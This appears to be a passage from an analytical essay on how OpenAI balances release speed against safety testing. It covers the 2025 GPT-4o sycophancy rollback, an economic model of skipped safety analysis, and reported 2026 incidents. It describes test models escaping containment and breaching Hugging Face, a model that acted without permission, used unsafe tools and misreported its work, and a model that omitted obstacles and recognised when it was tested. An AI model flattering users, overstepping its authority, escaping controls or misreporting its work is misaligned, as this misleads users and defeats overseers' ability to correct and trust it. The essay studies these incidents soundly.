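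Ratings based on frontier frameworks can also miss this kind of work. When Stelling and colleagues graded those frameworks, Microsoft was among the three lowest scorers for identifying risks, yet it has published the most about how it looks for risks in ordinary products. A hospital choosing radiology software would learn more from the Smart Impression case than from that score, though the case omits error rates, which would be even more useful.

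## OpenAI and the pressure to release quickly

Microsoft does not publish how often its reviews delay a launch, but OpenAI has disclosed more about its decisions. Since April 2025, it has explained why it released an update that it withdrew within days and why it cancelled another model before release. Both decisions help to show which findings can stop a release at a company that competes hard for customers and investors.

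### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to please users sycophancy.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update made the model more sycophantic. In one stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy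 in check. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the new signal probably made the problem worse.

The update did well on most of the checks before launch, including stored test questions about maths, coding, chat and personality. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, so they were unlikely to catch a model that praised an ordinary person's bad idea. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk and its researchers were studying emotional reliance.

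Some expert testers, who talk to each new model, said that the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based on their impressions alone. It launched the update because users had responded well, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a poor check for flattery. Users' approval had helped train the model to flatter, and OpenAI then treated users' approval in the test as evidence that the model was good, so a flattering model would tend to do well in both training and testing. The testers judged the answers by a different standard, so their doubts deserved more weight.

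OpenAI noticed the problem quickly. It watched early use for two days after completing the rollout, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B test looked good. Until then, it had used tests of hallucination and deception more to track progress than to stop releases. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some models early, and explain the known limitations of small updates.

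In May, OpenAI also acknowledged that it had not focused on people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and said this would become a larger part of its safety work. But emotional reliance was still not among its standard safety tests when it released GPT-5, its next major launch, in August.

### Less time to test and a clause about rivals

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models for dangers. Testers of GPT-4, released in 2023, had about six months.

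Less time does not necessarily mean worse testing. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework that month, it said it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. It had built automated tests to keep up, and experts would still make "deep dives" to check that these tests measured the right things. Automated tests can cover far more questions in a day than people can. But they can only detect the kinds of faults that somebody has thought of, and nobody had written a test for the fault in the GPT-4o update. A short schedule also leaves little time to act on what testers find.

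The revised framework lets OpenAI "adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and acknowledge the adjustment publicly. It also said it would keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reports that this provision drew criticism.

The clause uses the same reasoning as Google DeepMind's comparison with rival models and carries the same risk that standards will fall across the industry. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective would not prevent this, because each company could stay slightly stricter than the weakest competitor while all of them loosened their safeguards. The promise to announce any adjustment therefore matters, because outsiders could object at the first step.

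The framework also determines who weighs safety against delay. A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations. A board committee oversees these decisions. The people responsible for the company's commercial results can therefore overrule its safety advisers, subject to the board's oversight.

### The delays of 2026

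In the summer of 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and breached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, as CBS News recounts in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. In response, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks on models it meant to release, and did not restart a larger training run until 28 August.

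Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's stricter security caused significant costs and delays to research. Extra monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that Anthropic had just insisted it did not need to slow down, and that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

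OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and planned to follow it with GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but cancelled that release on 28 September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and for telling users what work it had done. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes went ahead with projects without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and described its actions inaccurately.

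Jain described a trade-off between obedience and persistence. GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy" than earlier models, meaning it was less likely to give up when a task became difficult. A model that gives up when it lacks permission to open a file may annoy its user, but one that finds another way to open it may do something the user did not authorise.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra at a commercially awkward time. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that Anthropic launched a competing model, Sonnet 5.5, on the same day, and that OpenAI's developer conference was about to begin. The decision is good evidence that test results can stop a release at OpenAI even under competitive pressure. But OpenAI still had other new models to sell, since GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and GPT-6.1 Sol was released on 29 September.

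A few days later, David Robinson published an essay in The Atlantic about his resignation from OpenAI. He had led the writing of its safety reports for 12 major releases and helped draft the Preparedness Framework. According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking enough care. He wanted AI companies to rely more on safety expertise from other fields. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* reports that he also argued that stronger incentives for safety would have to come from outside the companies.

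OpenAI replied that it does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds back models when necessary. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra supports its claim that it holds back models, but the Hugging Face breach counts against its claim to manage them safely, since OpenAI had failed to contain models that were still in testing. Robinson knew the process well, but his essay is one person's judgement of the company's culture and does not show how often a deadline changed a safety decision.

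OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after cancelling its predecessor. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the release came days before Anthropic's stock market debut, and that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The dates alone cannot show whether commercial pressure affected the decision to release the model.

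Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of poor reporting to users, so some form of the same weakness remained in the model it released, though it may have been much milder. To judge this, an outsider would need the cancelled and released models' scores on the same tests and the score that OpenAI required.

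GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. If a model behaves better during tests than in actual use, a good test result is weaker evidence that it is safe to release.

The day after the launch, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) stated that its new requirements "slow the pace of model releases". The requirements include stronger evidence of good behaviour during training, a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from there to customers, and safety cases. In September, OpenAI had described safety cases more cautiously, as an "aspirational north star" (The Indian Express, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*). The guidelines it published then covered only one stage of training, not the use of finished models.

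### Which tests stopped a release

The tests that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra concerned the model's general behaviour. A model that exceeds its authority could cause trouble in an accountant's office or a hospital, and OpenAI could see the problem without choosing a particular setting. The slower release of GPT-6 Astra in August also began with a general finding, which was that OpenAI could not rule out critical cyber capabilities.

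One apparent exception came in March 2026, when OpenAI shelved "adult mode", a plan to allow erotic conversations in ChatGPT. The Daily Perspective's *OpenAI shelves ChatGPT adult mode, pivoting away from consumer gambles* (2026) reports that the age-checking system made too many errors, and that advisers feared the feature could become a "suicide coach". Both problems depend on who uses the product and how. The article also reports that investors objected and that OpenAI was changing its priorities, so it is unclear whether the safety problems alone would have stopped the feature.

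OpenAI tests its models for particular uses. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results for HealthBench, conversations with simulated users in mental distress, and answers to people under 18. The section on health is about two pages long, while alignment gets more than 20. Length is a crude measure, but the published results do not show that a poor score on health would have delayed the launch. On 22 September, nearly three weeks after the release, OpenAI corrected the HealthBench figures because it had set up the test wrongly.

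General tests are the right way to find some faults, such as a model hiding what it has done. But OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promotes the models for specific work in law, sales, finance and accounting, and describes a version set up for lawyers. For each of these uses, the company could decide before launch which errors would be unacceptable and how many would delay the release, as Waymo says it does for its cars.

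### When it pays to skip an analysis

A simple model helps to explain why a company might do the general tests and neglect the others. Let D be what the company loses by delaying a release, including the cost of the analysis. Let H be the harm that the analysis can be expected to prevent, and s the share of this harm that the company would have borne itself, through lawsuits, lost customers and damage to its reputation. A company that cares only about money skips the analysis if

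D > s × H.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a company could spend four weeks analysing a new health feature. Waiting would cost it $20 million in profit and the work would cost $2 million, so D is $22 million. The analysis has a 20% chance of finding and preventing a fault that would do $300 million of harm, so H is $60 million. If the company would bear 10% of the harm, the analysis saves it only $6 million, so it releases the feature at once. Other people then bear an expected $54 million of harm.

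The company would do the analysis if it bore more than about 37% of the harm (22 ÷ 60). Liability, insurance and customers can all change the result:

| What changes | Cost of the analysis and delay | What the company saves or earns by doing it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $22 million | $6 million | Skips it |
| Courts make the company bear 40% of the harm | $22 million | $24 million | Does it |
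| It also has insurance that pays $20 million of that $24 million, at a fixed price | $22 million | $4 million | Skips it |
| The insurer cuts the price by $20 million for companies that do the analysis | $22 million | $24 million | Does it |
| Courts change nothing, but a customer worth $25 million in profit demands the analysis | $22 million | $31 million | Does it |

Liability works only if people can discover that a product harmed them and prove it. A family may never learn that better advice from a chatbot would have saved someone from a stroke. Lawsuits also take years, and no company can pay more in damages than it is worth, so liability only weakly deters the largest disasters.

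OpenAI faces growing legal pressure over safety. Several states have sued it over alleged harm to users who sought emotional support. California sued in November 2026 over the Hugging Face breach and other incidents, and its attorney general alleges that OpenAI's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Florida has gone further by asking a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks. If the court agreed, OpenAI would have to complete those checks even if they delayed a release.

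Insurance can make companies less careful if they all pay the same price, because the insurer then pays for harm they might otherwise have tried to prevent. Insurance is more helpful if the insurer can tell good safety analysis from bad and set prices accordingly. That is difficult for a new kind of product with few past claims, especially if its model changes every few months.

**Large customers** have the bargaining power to demand evidence of safety before they buy, but a teenager who uses a free chatbot does not. England's health service, for example, requires a safety case from the makers of AI scribes, although many suppliers and hospitals have not complied.

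Common rules reduce the cost of waiting. Suppose that $12 million of the $20 million in lost profit is business that would go to a rival who released first. If every company does the same analysis, nobody loses this business, and the cost to each falls from $22 million to $10 million. Suppose also that each company bears 20% of the harm, or $12 million. Each is then $2 million better off if all do the analysis than if none does. But a company that acted alone would incur $22 million in costs to save $12 million, so none would go first.

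On 30 November OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable their models may become, and show adequate safeguards before passing each one. It argued that a company that holds back on its own can lose ground to competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). A company might therefore sincerely ask for rules that it would not follow alone. OpenAI has also agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls under an accord with the White House.

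Rules need enforcement, though. In the example, a company that broke the rule while its rivals obeyed it would save $10 million. If it also won $12 million of their business, that would offset its $12 million share of the harm, leaving it $10 million better off than if it had obeyed. The penalty would have to exceed $10 million to remove that gain. California's maximum fine of $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework would not be enough.

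The model fits the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra fairly well. An agent that exceeds its authority harms the paying customers who gave it work, and they are likely to notice and complain. After the Hugging Face breach, regulators and journalists were also watching for this fault. OpenAI would therefore have borne a large share of the harm, much larger than if a chatbot's advice led someone to see a doctor too late. A less cynical explanation is that OpenAI's staff consider losing control of their models the greater danger.

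The GPT-4o update fits this pattern less well. OpenAI misjudged the evidence it had. It had not skipped the tests to save time, and its account does not mention a deadline or a competitor. A company also has to guess H before it does the analysis, but it can more easily see what it would lose by a delay, so even well-meaning managers may underestimate a danger that nobody has looked for yet.

### The case for speed

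Delay also hurts people who would have benefited from the product. In the invented example, suppose users would lose $15 million in benefits during four weeks without the health feature. The business that moves to a rival is not a loss to society, so waiting costs society $25 million ($10 million for the company and $15 million for users). The analysis is still worthwhile because it prevents $60 million of harm. If the chance of a serious fault were 5% instead of 20%, the analysis would prevent only $15 million of harm, and an immediate release would be better for society as a whole.

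OpenAI found that, on a test of multi-step professional work, GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points and cost less than a third as much to run. But customers who waited for it could still use GPT-6 Astra, so they lost only the difference between the two. The modest time savings in randomised trials of AI scribes suggest that test scores may also exaggerate the practical benefit. Users may lose more when a developer delays an entirely new kind of product, but that is also when the developer knows least about the hazards.

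Delaying a release can cause harm if the new model is safer than the one it replaces. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted attempts to get around its safeguards much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that monitoring flagged about half as much serious misbehaviour. Transluce also found in independent tests that recent models handled simulated mental health crises much better than older ones.

However, new models are not safer in every respect. The UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised attacks on a simulated software supply chain. OpenAI found that it had become easier to persuade GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol to ignore their safeguards, and only partly corrected this. The 2025 GPT-4o update was also more sycophantic than the version it replaced.

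A company therefore has to compare the old and new models on the task they will be used for. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a triage chatbot misses 4% of emergencies. Its developer thinks there is a 75% chance that the new version misses 2%, and a 25% chance that it has an undiscovered fault and misses 10%. On average it would miss 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 10% = 4%, so switching immediately would bring no expected improvement. A short test that revealed any fault would let the developer release the new version only if it was better. But if the test took years, patients would keep getting the old version's advice all that time, even if the new version was better.

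OpenAI argues that it cannot predict every problem and that real use reveals subtle ones, such as a change in tone. It releases a system, finds problems and strengthens the safeguards, a practice it calls "iterative deployment". Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* reports Robinson's objections that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that such failures become more dangerous as models become more capable.

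OpenAI's record supports both arguments. GPT-4o's sycophancy became clear within days of real use, after the company's own tests had missed it. OpenAI could also undo the release because it still had the previous version. But the company had expanded the release from a small trial to all its users in two days, and a slower expansion would have exposed fewer people to the sycophancy.

More users in the first stage would not have helped much, because OpenAI was measuring whether people liked the answers. To learn from a staged release, a company has to decide beforehand what would count as harm and what result would make it stop the release. It also needs enough users to detect rare harm. By the 3/n rule, a trial in which none of 10,000 users is seriously harmed is still compatible with a rate of 3 in 10,000, which would be 150,000 people among 500 million users.

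OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra more gradually, first to selected cybersecurity customers and then to other paying users. The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that people on the free and cheapest plans did not get it. Starting with cybersecurity customers makes sense for a model whose main known danger is cyberattacks, because they can use its abilities for defence and are well placed to notice attacks. OpenAI would learn much less from them about how the model answers a lonely teenager or a patient with chest pain, so each of those uses would need its own first stage of release.

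A staged release does not prevent harm that happens before it begins. The models that breached Hugging Face were still in testing. In September, another model in training got around OpenAI's network controls and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its strongest models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. OpenAI has since built a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order.
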